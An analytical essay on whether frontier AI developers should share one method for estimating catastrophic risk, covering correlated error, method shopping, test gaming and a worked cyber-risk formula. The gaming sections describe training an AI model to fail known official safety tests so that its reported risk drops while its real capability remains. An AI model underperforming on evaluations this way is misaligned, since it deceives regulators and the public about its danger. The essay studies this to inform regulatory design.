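# Correlated error and gaming when AI developers share one method for estimating risk

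## What a shared method would be, and how AI risk is estimated now

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they release a system, they assess how much it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, the sabotage of a power grid, or an AI system acting beyond its operators' control. Each company does this in its own way. Under a *shared method*, all developers would compute their risk figures by one prescribed procedure, with the same scenarios, inputs, tests and formulas. *Harmonization* means replacing the separate procedures with a shared one, in whole or in part.

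If every frontier developer computed catastrophic risk by the same procedure, one company's figure would mean the same as another's. But a mistake in the procedure would affect every company's figure at once, and every company would know in advance which measurements decide its result. Regulators of chemical plants, banks, cars and nuclear power stations have all dealt with some version of this problem. Their experience matters because AI regulators have not yet prescribed such a procedure, so there is no record of how one works for AI.

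### The parts of a risk estimate

A *risk estimate* states how likely some harm is and how large it would be. A good one is based on a *risk model*, an explicit chain from hazard to harm with a probability or a quantity at each step. (A risk model is an analysis, separate from the AI model whose dangers it describes.) The technique comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and used a logical tree to combine those probabilities into a figure for the whole accident.

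An example with invented numbers shows how this would work for AI. Suppose a developer wants to know how much its new AI model adds to the risk of a cyberattack on a power grid that does more than $1 billion of damage. Its analysts assume that 20 capable groups attempt such an attack each year, that a group with the AI model's help breaks into the grid's control network 5% of the time, and that one break-in in a hundred does damage on that scale. The expected number of catastrophes per year is then

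20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01,

or about one in a century. Without the AI model, the analysts think, the groups would get in only 2% of the time, which gives 0.004. So the AI model adds 0.006 a year.

The analysts infer the 5%, which nobody has observed, from an *indicator*, a measurable quantity used as an input to a risk model. Here the indicator is the share of practice break-ins that the AI model completes in a laboratory test, say 60%. The analysts need a rule to convert that 60% in the laboratory into 5% in the real world. A *threshold* is a level at which the developer has committed to act, such as by adding safeguards or withholding the system. If the threshold is an added 0.005 a year, this AI model is over it.

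Suppose a second developer tests an equally capable AI model. It also scores 60%, but this company's analysts think that a laboratory score of 60% corresponds to 4% in the real world. Their estimate is 0.008 a year, of which the AI model adds 0.004, and the company releases the model. An outsider who sees only the two published figures would conclude that the second AI model is a third less dangerous than the first. The whole difference comes from the rule each company uses to convert laboratory scores into real-world figures, and the evidence may not favour either company's rule.

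Real assessments seldom produce a number like 0.006. Developers mostly stop at the indicator, or at a verbal judgement of what the AI model can do, and set their thresholds there. That makes the comparison even harder, because analysts don't write down their assumptions about attackers and damage.

### Degrees of sharing

Developers could share very little of this or all of it. The table takes the grid example and adds one element at a time.

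| What developers share | In the grid example | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting format | Everyone reports added catastrophes per year, with a range | Everything behind the figure |
| Scenarios | Everyone analyses a grid attack by outside groups | Tests, input values, formulas |
| Tests | Everyone runs the same practice break-ins | Input values, and what a score means |
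| Input values | Everyone assumes 20 groups and one disaster per hundred break-ins | How to convert scores and combine the steps |
| Formulas | Everyone converts 60% into 5% and multiplies in the same way | How to carry out the tests |
| The number itself | One body computes 0.006 and everyone adopts it | Nothing in the calculation |

Actual schemes need not follow this order. For instance, companies can run the same test while disagreeing about scenarios. But the dangers grow with each element added, because any mistake in a shared element affects every estimate, and developers can game any element that is fixed and public.

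A common reporting format carries almost no danger of correlated error or gaming. With common scenarios, a threat missing from the list is missing for everyone. If the list covers only outside groups, for example, no company has to consider an employee of the grid operator. Common tests give every developer the same blind spots, and also let each developer know what its AI model will face. More subtly, common formulas hide uncertainty. The disagreement between 4% and 5% in the example was a sign that the analysts did not know the answer. If everyone has to write 5%, that sign disappears even though the analysts still don't know. And when one body computes the number, there is no second figure to check it against.

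### What the law says about method

Current rules either belong near the top of the table or fall outside it. The most specific is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers of the most advanced AI models can sign as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for both risk modelling and risk estimation, using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define those methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. The Code also lets signatories express their estimates in words or figures.

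The gap has a technical cause. Classical risk assessment works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, as they can for a reactor, which has known components and a known operating range. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, describe several different attempts to adapt the classical methods. One estimates risk scenario by scenario. Another sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. A third works systematically through the aspects of an AI system that could produce a hazard, and reports bands of risk instead of single probabilities. Three developers could each choose a different approach and reasonably claim to be at the state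 of the art, but a regulator would have no obvious way to compare their results.

American state law leaves developers at least as much room. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by the lawyer Tam. The act defines a catastrophe as, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Californian developers therefore share an end point for their risk models, but each decides and describes how its model gets from an AI system to that end point. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and also prescribes no calculation. Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before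 release, but Tam reports that none has become law.

Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, publish their frameworks and respond to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the government released no draft legislation with the announcement and left definitions and thresholds for later consultation.

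### How the companies' frameworks differ

Because the method is left open, companies have devised their own. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Its first edition, in 2024, found that every policy then in existence relied on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or to automate AI research. The policies share this approach but differ beyond that.

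AI developers differ in which dangers they track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework, and that September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A highly persuasive AI system could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind for a capability that OpenAI's framework no longer tracked.

Developers also measure added danger from different starting points. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical risk compares the help a novice gets from the AI model with the tools available in 2021. The test in Meta's February 2025 framework was whether an AI model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the result depended on what else was available at the time. If a rival has just released an equally capable system, an AI model can be far more helpful than the 2021 tools without uniquely enabling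 anything. In the grid example, this is a disagreement over the 2% that the analysts subtract.

The form of the threshold also varies. Most companies describe a capability in words and leave their staff to judge whether an AI model has it. xAI's framework of August 2025 used a test score for one of its risks. The company would accept an AI model for deployment if it answered dishonestly less than half the time on a public honesty test called MASK. Outsiders can check a score far more easily than a verbal judgement, though it is weaker evidence about real-world harm. These details come from 2025 versions, and companies revise the documents often (Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026), which also makes it harder to compare one year's assessment with the next.

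### Moves towards common methods

The most ambitious plan for common standards comes from the companies themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before release, modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were pressing ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards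 Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese financial journalist 李, reports that SAFA plans to support third-party testing before deployment, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which AI models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. In the table's terms, these tasks concern reporting formats and tests. None of them is a formula for catastrophic risk, but setting common tests and benchmarks would standardize much of what such a formula needs.

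李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly released AI models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. No first-hand source confirms that it has launched, and the companies' target date has not passed.

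Governments have also taken steps toward a shared method, though looser ones. On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a post called *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges for frontier AI organizations. Best practice is looser than a prescribed procedure, since a company can follow it and still choose its own formulas. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories of a voluntary White House accord on AI, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in December to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They share the deadline, but the standards are internal to each company.

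Pressure for something firmer is still growing. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wants American legislation to include risk assessment requirements, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Requiring developers to assess risk is some way short of requiring them to use one method, though a proposal published in July 2026 would harmonize the thresholds themselves.

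### Comparability and the two objections to it

The case for a shared method starts with regulators, who without standard methods have only qualitative descriptions and a variety of competing approaches, according to Jackson and colleagues. They cannot tell which of two companies runs the greater risk, or apply one limit to both. They also cannot easily follow a single company over time, because a change of method between two releases can look like a fall in risk. A developer that picks its own method can also practise *method shopping*, which means choosing whichever of several defensible methods gives the lowest figure. The second company in the grid example may have sincerely believed its 4% figure, or it may have chosen that figure to stay under the threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell which.

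There are two objections to this case, and either could hold without the other. The first is *common-mode error*, an error that enters every estimate because all of them rest on the same assumption, data or tool. Suppose the shared rule converts a laboratory rate of 60% into a real-world rate of 5%, but the true real-world rate is 10%. Every developer whose AI model has that laboratory rate then reports an added risk of 0.006 a year instead of the true 0.016. Because the figures agree, there is no outlier to prompt anyone to recheck them.

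The other objection is *gaming*, which means lowering the reported risk figure without lowering the risk by as much. A developer that knows the practice break-ins in advance can train its AI model to refuse or fail those particular tasks. The score drops from 60% to 40%, and so the official risk figure drops too, but an attacker who words the request slightly differently still gets nearly as much help as before.

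## The arithmetic of shared error and of a fixed target

Whether these two dangers outweigh the benefits of a shared method depends on how large the errors in risk estimates are, how much developers share those errors, and how easily a company can lower its estimate without lowering its risk. A small statistical model can roughly quantify all of this.

### Shared error and own error

Risk models multiply the estimates for each step, so an analyst who halves one probability in the grid example halves the final figure. Base-10 logarithms are easier to work with because errors at different steps can then be added. An error of −1 means the estimate is a tenth of the true risk, and +1 means it is ten times the true risk. The developers in the earlier example who reported 0.006 when the true risk was 0.016 made an error of −0.43.

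Let t be the logarithm of the true risk, and suppose for simplicity that all developers have equally dangerous systems. Developer i's estimate is then

xᵢ = t + c + eᵢ

Here c is the error that all developers share, and eᵢ is each developer's *own error*, which is independent of everyone else's. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so for now nobody in the model is trying to get a low figure. Their sum has standard deviation σ. The *error correlation* ρ is the share of the total variance σ² that comes from c, so c has variance ρσ² and each eᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². It is also the correlation between any two developers' total errors.

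Each element that developers harmonize raises ρ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that σ² is 1, with 0.2 coming from the number of attackers, 0.3 from the damage per break-in, and 0.5 from the conversion of laboratory scores. If the developers estimate all three independently, ρ is 0. If they adopt common values for attackers and damage, ρ is 0.5. If they also adopt the same conversion rule, ρ is 1 and their figures agree exactly.

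A regulator with n separate estimates would naturally average them. The own errors partly cancel and the shared error does not, so

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

However many developers there are, the variance never falls below ρσ². Another way to see this is to work out how many fully independent estimates would give an equally good average. This *effective number* is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

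Five developers' estimates are equivalent to 5 independent estimates when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, 1.67 when ρ is 0.5, and 1.09 when ρ is 0.9. Adding developers barely helps when ρ is 0.5, since even a hundred are equivalent to slightly less than two independent estimates.

### When one mistake is enough

Suppose there are five developers and σ is 1, which means about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. This value of σ is only an illustration, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to measure it. Each developer has a 15.9% probability of understating its risk tenfold or more. The table gives the probability of such an understatement in the average of the five estimates, in all five at once, and in at least one of them.

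| Error correlation ρ | Average is tenfold too low | All five are | At least one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 1.5% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 14.9% | 8% | 26% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The expected number of developers who make the mistake is about 0.8 out of five in every row. Correlation only affects how often they make it together. When errors are independent, usually at least one developer has badly understated the risk, and almost always at least one has not. When the error is fully shared, all five have badly understated the risk about one time in six, and the rest of the time none have.

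A shared method can be much better or much worse than separate ones, depending on how many developers must make a mistake for a catastrophe to happen. Some dangers are *all-fail*: they do harm only if every developer misses them. A new way of misusing AI systems is all-fail if any one company could notice and report it, and the others would then add safeguards. Sharing a method makes this kind of failure more than a thousand times as likely in the example (15.9% against 0.01%). Other dangers are *any-fail*: one developer's mistake is enough. If a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download and it turns out to help people make biological weapons, the danger remains even if four competitors estimated their own risks correctly. Sharing a method cuts the probability of this kind of failure from 57.8% to 15.9%.

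Most of the catastrophes that worry AI regulators look any-fail at first sight, which would favour a shared method. But a regulator can keep a single understated estimate from leading to a release if it sees all five figures, knows that the five systems are about equally capable, and can hold back the company whose figure is suspiciously low. This requires comparable figures and legal power, and most regulators currently have neither. A regulator who acted on the highest figure would also often stop safe systems, because the model is symmetrical and, with independent errors, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one developer overstates its risk tenfold.

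Banking illustrates another reason to worry about joint mistakes more than their probability suggests. An economy can absorb the failure of one bank, but the damage grows disproportionately when many fail together. Each bank may be right, from its own point of view, to copy the strategy that looks safest, but if they all do, they become exposed to the same shock. AI developers could end up in the same position if each adopted the best available method.

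### The unilateralist's curse

The any-fail column is a version of a problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result. They all want what is best for the world, and each estimates the step's value with an independent, unbiased error. A harmful step still goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. With five people, errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a true value of −1, this happens 57.8% of the time, by the same calculation as in the table. The probability rises with the number of people.

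Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the familiar idea that groups judge better than individuals. As a group grows, its average judgement improves, but its most optimistic judgement gets further from the truth, and in these situations the most optimistic person decides. AI developers fit this description fairly well, except that they also profit from releasing their systems, which presumably makes them more optimistic than the altruists in the model.

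A shared method is one way to avoid the curse, because identical estimates can't include an outlier. Another is for each person to require a margin before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large it should be when the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. One of two possible actors should go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and one of four only if it exceeds 1. By analogy, a developer with several competitors could keep its own method but require its risk figure to be well below the threshold before it releases anything, though this works only if the competitors do the same.

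Bostrom and colleagues draw general advice from the model, a "principle of conformity", which is contested. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites the paper's own concession that the historical record does not support the principle. Many steps that most people opposed turned out well. I think the arithmetic survives this objection but its application is in doubt, because the curse matters much less when a step is merely unpopular than when it is harmful.

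### A shared method may also be more accurate

So far σ has stayed fixed, but in practice harmonization may shrink it, because a procedure that many experts have checked should contain fewer mistakes than one a company's own team wrote in a hurry. For a shared method to match the average of five independent estimates, σ would have to fall from 1 to 0.45, which means a typical error of a factor of 2.8 instead of ten. That seems achievable. To match their protection against an all-fail danger, σ would have to fall to 0.27, a typical error of less than a factor of two, which would be hard to achieve for any estimate of a rare catastrophe. For an any-fail danger, the shared method needn't be more accurate at all. Even a very noisy method, if unbiased, would understate the risk at most half the time, which is still less than 57.8%.

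These comparisons flatter the separate estimates, however, because they assume that ρ starts at zero.

### Are separate estimates really independent?

Software engineers tested this assumption in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions from one specification, running all of them, and taking a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, most of them are very unlikely to be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

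Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. It had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against fifteen geometrical conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same carefully debugged specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

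Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults all appeared at both universities, so geography didn't explain them. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do.

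The likeliest explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee put this into a formula. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. It varies from input to input, and the probability that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. For example, if two programs each fail 10% of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest, each fails once in a thousand inputs. Independence would predict a joint failure once in a million inputs, but the true rate is once in ten thousand. The programs fail together because the same inputs are hard for both, even though the programmers share nothing except the problem. Knight and Leveson found some support for this in their questionnaires, in which the students gave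 surprisingly similar answers about which parts were difficult.

The same is probably true of AI risk estimates. Every developer finds it hard to convert a laboratory score into a real-world success rate, and analysts who read the same research may well make the same mistake. So ρ is above zero even without a shared method, and adopting one removes less diversity than the first row of the table suggests.

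Separate work can still help. On every case in Knight and Leveson's data, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right, so a vote among all of them would never have failed. The experiment also covered only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Its findings were controversial, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some supporters of the technique had described their work inaccurately.

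Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can establish that separate versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson needed a million test cases to find their 1,255 joint failures. A regulator estimating ρ for AI catastrophes would have no such supply of cases and would have to rely on the assumptions and data that developers share.

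### A simulated industry with one risk model or several

Insurers are a closer parallel, because they use risk models to decide how much risk to take on. The European Union's Solvency II rules require their models to be certified, and many firms buy them from a few specialist vendors. In a Bermuda survey, the share of insurers relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021) simulated what happens when an entire industry does this.

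Their insurers cover catastrophes in four regions. Each of the four risk models underestimates the danger in one region and overestimates it in the other three, so all four are equally accurate overall. The researchers ran the simulation 400 times with every firm using the same model, and then 400 times each with the firms divided among two, three and four models. Each set of runs used the same catastrophes, so any difference in the results comes from the variety of models.

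With one model, more than a tenth of all firms went bankrupt together on 4,212 occasions, compared with 3,013 with two models and 1,561 with four. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. Similarly, in the five-developer example, correlation makes mistakes coincide without changing their expected number. Using four models also roughly halved the number of risks that insurers left without cover.

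Heinrich and colleagues call the setting "an entirely hypothetical world", and its design partly determines the result. Every model in the simulation is equally good, so it can't be used to judge whether an industry should give up one excellent model for four mediocre ones. It also measures harm by joint bankruptcies, so the danger it models is close to an all-fail one. Within those limits, adding a second model brings a large part of the benefit, cutting the number of mass bankruptcies by more than a quarter. A regulator who wanted some protection from common-mode error might therefore need only one alternative to the shared method, although someone would have to decide what to do when the two disagree.

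### Choosing the lowest of several methods

All of this assumes honest estimates. If developers want a low figure, separate methods have a weakness that the table above leaves out.

Suppose a company runs five defensible methods, each unbiased and with independent errors, and publishes the lowest result. On average, that result lies 1.16σ below the truth, or a factor of about 15 if σ is one order of magnitude. This can happen without dishonesty, since the company's analysts may sincerely find fault with the methods that gave alarming results and see no reason to re-examine the one that did not.

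The bias depends on how many methods there are and how much they differ. With two methods to choose from, the factor is only about 3.7. With five methods, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the bias to 0.82σ, a factor of 6.6, because methods that share errors give more similar estimates.

Method shopping also undoes the protection that separate estimates should give. Averaging does not help, since every figure in the average is too low. If all five developers choose from the same five published methods, and their systems are alike, they will all choose the same one. The probability that all of them understate the risk tenfold is then 57.8%, compared with 15.9% if a regulator had picked one of the methods at random and made everyone use it. Letting developers choose their method can therefore produce more common-mode error than prescribing one. The regulator can prevent this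 by making each developer commit to a method before seeing any results, but only if the developer cannot guess which method will give it the lowest estimate.

### Gaming a fixed method

If a single method is prescribed, developers can't shop for a favorable one, but they also know exactly what to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom's classic paper on this problem, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), analyzes an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If effort on one task comes at the expense of effort on another, stronger rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the rest.

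A developer's measurable task is to lower the official figure, and it will do so in the cheapest way. Suppose the figure has to fall tenfold, which is a drop of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The developer can achieve part of the drop by making the system safer (a) and the rest by training it to do badly on the official tests (g), so that a + g = 1. If costs rise with the square of each amount and safety work is four times as expensive, the total cost is 4a² + g², which is lowest when a = 0.2 and g = 0.8. The official figure then falls tenfold, but the true risk falls only by a factor of 1.6. If costs instead rose in proportion to each amount, the developer would spend everything on training the system to do badly on the tests, and the true risk would not fall at all.

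Developers facing the same method and similar costs will behave in much the same way, so the 0.8 acts as a shared error that makes their models look safer than they are. In this example the bias is smaller than the 1.16 from shopping among five independent methods and about the same as the 0.82 from shopping among correlated ones. The costs are invented, so the exact comparison doesn't matter, but the example suggests that the choice between regimes depends on an empirical question: whether it is easier to find a flattering method or to train an AI model to pass a known test. The answer may also change over time, because companies get better at beating a fixed test the longer it stays in use, while shopping is limited by the number of methods that experts will accept.

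The magazine *U.S. News* ranks law schools in the United States with a published formula, a weighted sum of known indicators. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that schools have gamed this formula by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

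One remedy that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis is to attach weaker consequences to the risk estimate. A company has much less reason to game its estimate if slightly exceeding a threshold means answering more questions than if it means losing a billion-dollar product. But a threshold with weak consequences also gives developers little reason to make their systems safer.

### Keeping the target uncertain

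The other remedy is to keep developers from knowing exactly how the regulator will judge them. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who can't predict the questions have to study the whole syllabus. If a regulator draws each year's tests at random from ten sets, training a system to fail one set helps the developer one year in ten, while making the system safer helps every year. This assumes tricks that work on one set don't work on the others. A supervisor that keeps its formula secret relies on the same effect.

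Ederer and colleagues worked out when such uncertainty is worth having. In their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, and only the agent knows which it finds easier. The principal, who sets the rewards, wants reasonable effort on both. If the reward formula is known and linear, the agent concentrates too heavily on the easier task. So the principal announces that it will toss a coin between two formulas, one giving more weight to the first task and the other to the second. An agent that dislikes risk will then work on both as insurance, but the principal has to pay it for bearing the uncertainty.

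The coin toss can be worthwhile only if the agent knows something the principal doesn't about how hard each task is for it, the agent dislikes risk enough to insure itself by working on both tasks, and the principal has a strong enough need for balanced effort. The first and third conditions probably hold for frontier AI. Developers know far better than any regulator which tests their systems can learn to beat. Balanced effort also matters a great deal, because closing one of two routes achieves little when attackers will use the other.

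The doubtful condition is that developers are averse to risk. A company that needs a release to survive will spread its effort across every test it might face. A very large company may accept an occasional failed assessment as routine, and then choosing the test by coin toss would do little to change how it divides its effort.

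## A proposed common method for AI risk, worked through

Readers can try this arithmetic on a real proposal, published in July 2026. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that all frontier developers should share a set of minimum danger thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and one way of measuring whether an AI model has crossed them. The paper came out of a research training programme and has no official standing, but it gives nearly every number it uses, so a reader can change one and see what happens to every developer's result.

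### Six steps from scenario to risk figure

The calculation builds on a method from the research organization SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, then drop the combinations that are implausible or rare. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations.
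2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose the indicators. A suitable test resembles the attack, has the confidence of other researchers, and is still too hard for current AI models to complete.
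5. Ask experts what each test result implies. If an AI model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, how likely is a criminal group that uses it to break in? The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and revise them, giving a range as well as a best guess.
6. Draw values at random from those ranges many times and combine them. The result is a distribution of annual damage instead of a single figure.

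Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists, through ransomware attacks on small and large companies, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

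Anterola and colleagues keep the structure but simplify the last two steps. They chose most of the values themselves instead of asking a panel, and they use single values where the method calls for ranges. They call these values "author-calibrated priors", meaning informed guesses, and say that a mature version would replace them.

### The formula

For one type of attack, let N be the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. As in the grid example, the three multiply to give the expected annual harm, and the AI model adds the difference between that figure with AI and without it. The proposal sums this difference over all types of attack and scales it by how widely the developer releases the AI model:

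added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without. The multiplier s is 1 when anyone can use the AI model through a public online interface. Anterola and colleagues set it at 2 when the developer publishes the AI model for download, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. Under *trusted access*, where the company checks who its customers are, s ranges from 0.001 for amateur criminals to 0.09 for national intelligence services, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

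### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues start with the world's annual cybercrime damage without AI, which they put at $500 billion. They take this from an early 2026 study by Lukosiute and colleagues, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on security. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

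The table divides the $500 billion among types of attack and shows what a public release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate: existing, extra | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 10%, 12% | $19.2bn |
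| Common malware | 20 million | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 10%, 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 17%, 20% | $15bn |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 20%, 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 50%, 60% | $12bn |
| Data theft and extortion | 25,000 | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 50%, 60% | $6bn |
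| Four types by the most capable attackers | about 3,300 | $50 million to $10bn | $90bn | 2–5% | 10–20%, 1% or less | $0.25bn |
| Total | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

One example is ransomware against large firms. Without AI, there are 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for an annual total of $100 billion. The AI model adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, raising the total by $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AISI, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network six times out of ten.

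Anterola and colleagues compare the total, $67.9 billion, with a limit of $1 billion a year, taken from California's definition of a catastrophe. To meet that limit, a developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. With the multipliers they assume, the estimate for trusted access is $0.32 billion, which is below the limit. They stress that no one has shown that any real safeguards reduce exposure that much, and they offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

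### What a wrong baseline does

Every figure in the last column is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, so moving the baseline to either end of its interval changes them all by the same factor.

| True cybercrime damage | Added harm, public access | Added harm, trusted access | Exposure that meets the $1bn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6bn | $0.06bn | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9bn | $0.32bn | 1.5% |
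| $1 trillion | $135.8bn | $0.63bn | 0.7% |

If the true figure is $100 billion, every developer has overstated its added harm fivefold, and companies have paid for safeguards nearly five times as strict as the limit requires. If the true figure is $1 trillion, every developer has reported half its added harm, and each one that just met the 1.5% target is adding $2 billion of harm a year. On the logarithmic scale of the previous section, the shared error c is +0.7 in the first case and −0.3 in the second.

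This error does not affect comparisons between developers. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the network attack twice in ten attempts, is $55.9 billion, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is 21% higher whatever the baseline. A regulator could therefore use the shared method to learn which AI model is more dangerous, but not whether either is acceptable. The error does not change the verdict on public access either, because the estimate for public access is over the limit in every row. Anterola and colleagues confine their strong claims to that verdict.

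Separate methods might not avoid the problem, since five companies would probably look up the same few estimates of cybercrime. But the companies might disagree about what to count. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, and a company that used this as its baseline would estimate $2.3 billion of added harm instead of $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues are right to reject that baseline as far too low, because most victims don't report. But a regulator who saw a thirtyfold gap between two companies' estimates would at least know that the baseline matters.

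### A less visible assumption

The confidence interval shows that the baseline is uncertain, but nothing similar flags the other assumptions in the calculation. For example, the table applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, so it assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing from the AI model. A reasonable analyst could fill in the formula differently.

If existing attackers in the first six rows also reach the higher success rates, the added harm is about $164 billion and the exposure limit falls from 1.5% to 0.6%. Trusted access then comes to $0.8 billion, just within the limit. If the baseline is also at the top of its interval, trusted access comes to $1.6 billion and fails. Together, these two debatable assumptions can change the result from pass to fail for the kind of release developers are most likely to propose, and under a shared method it would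 change for every developer at once.

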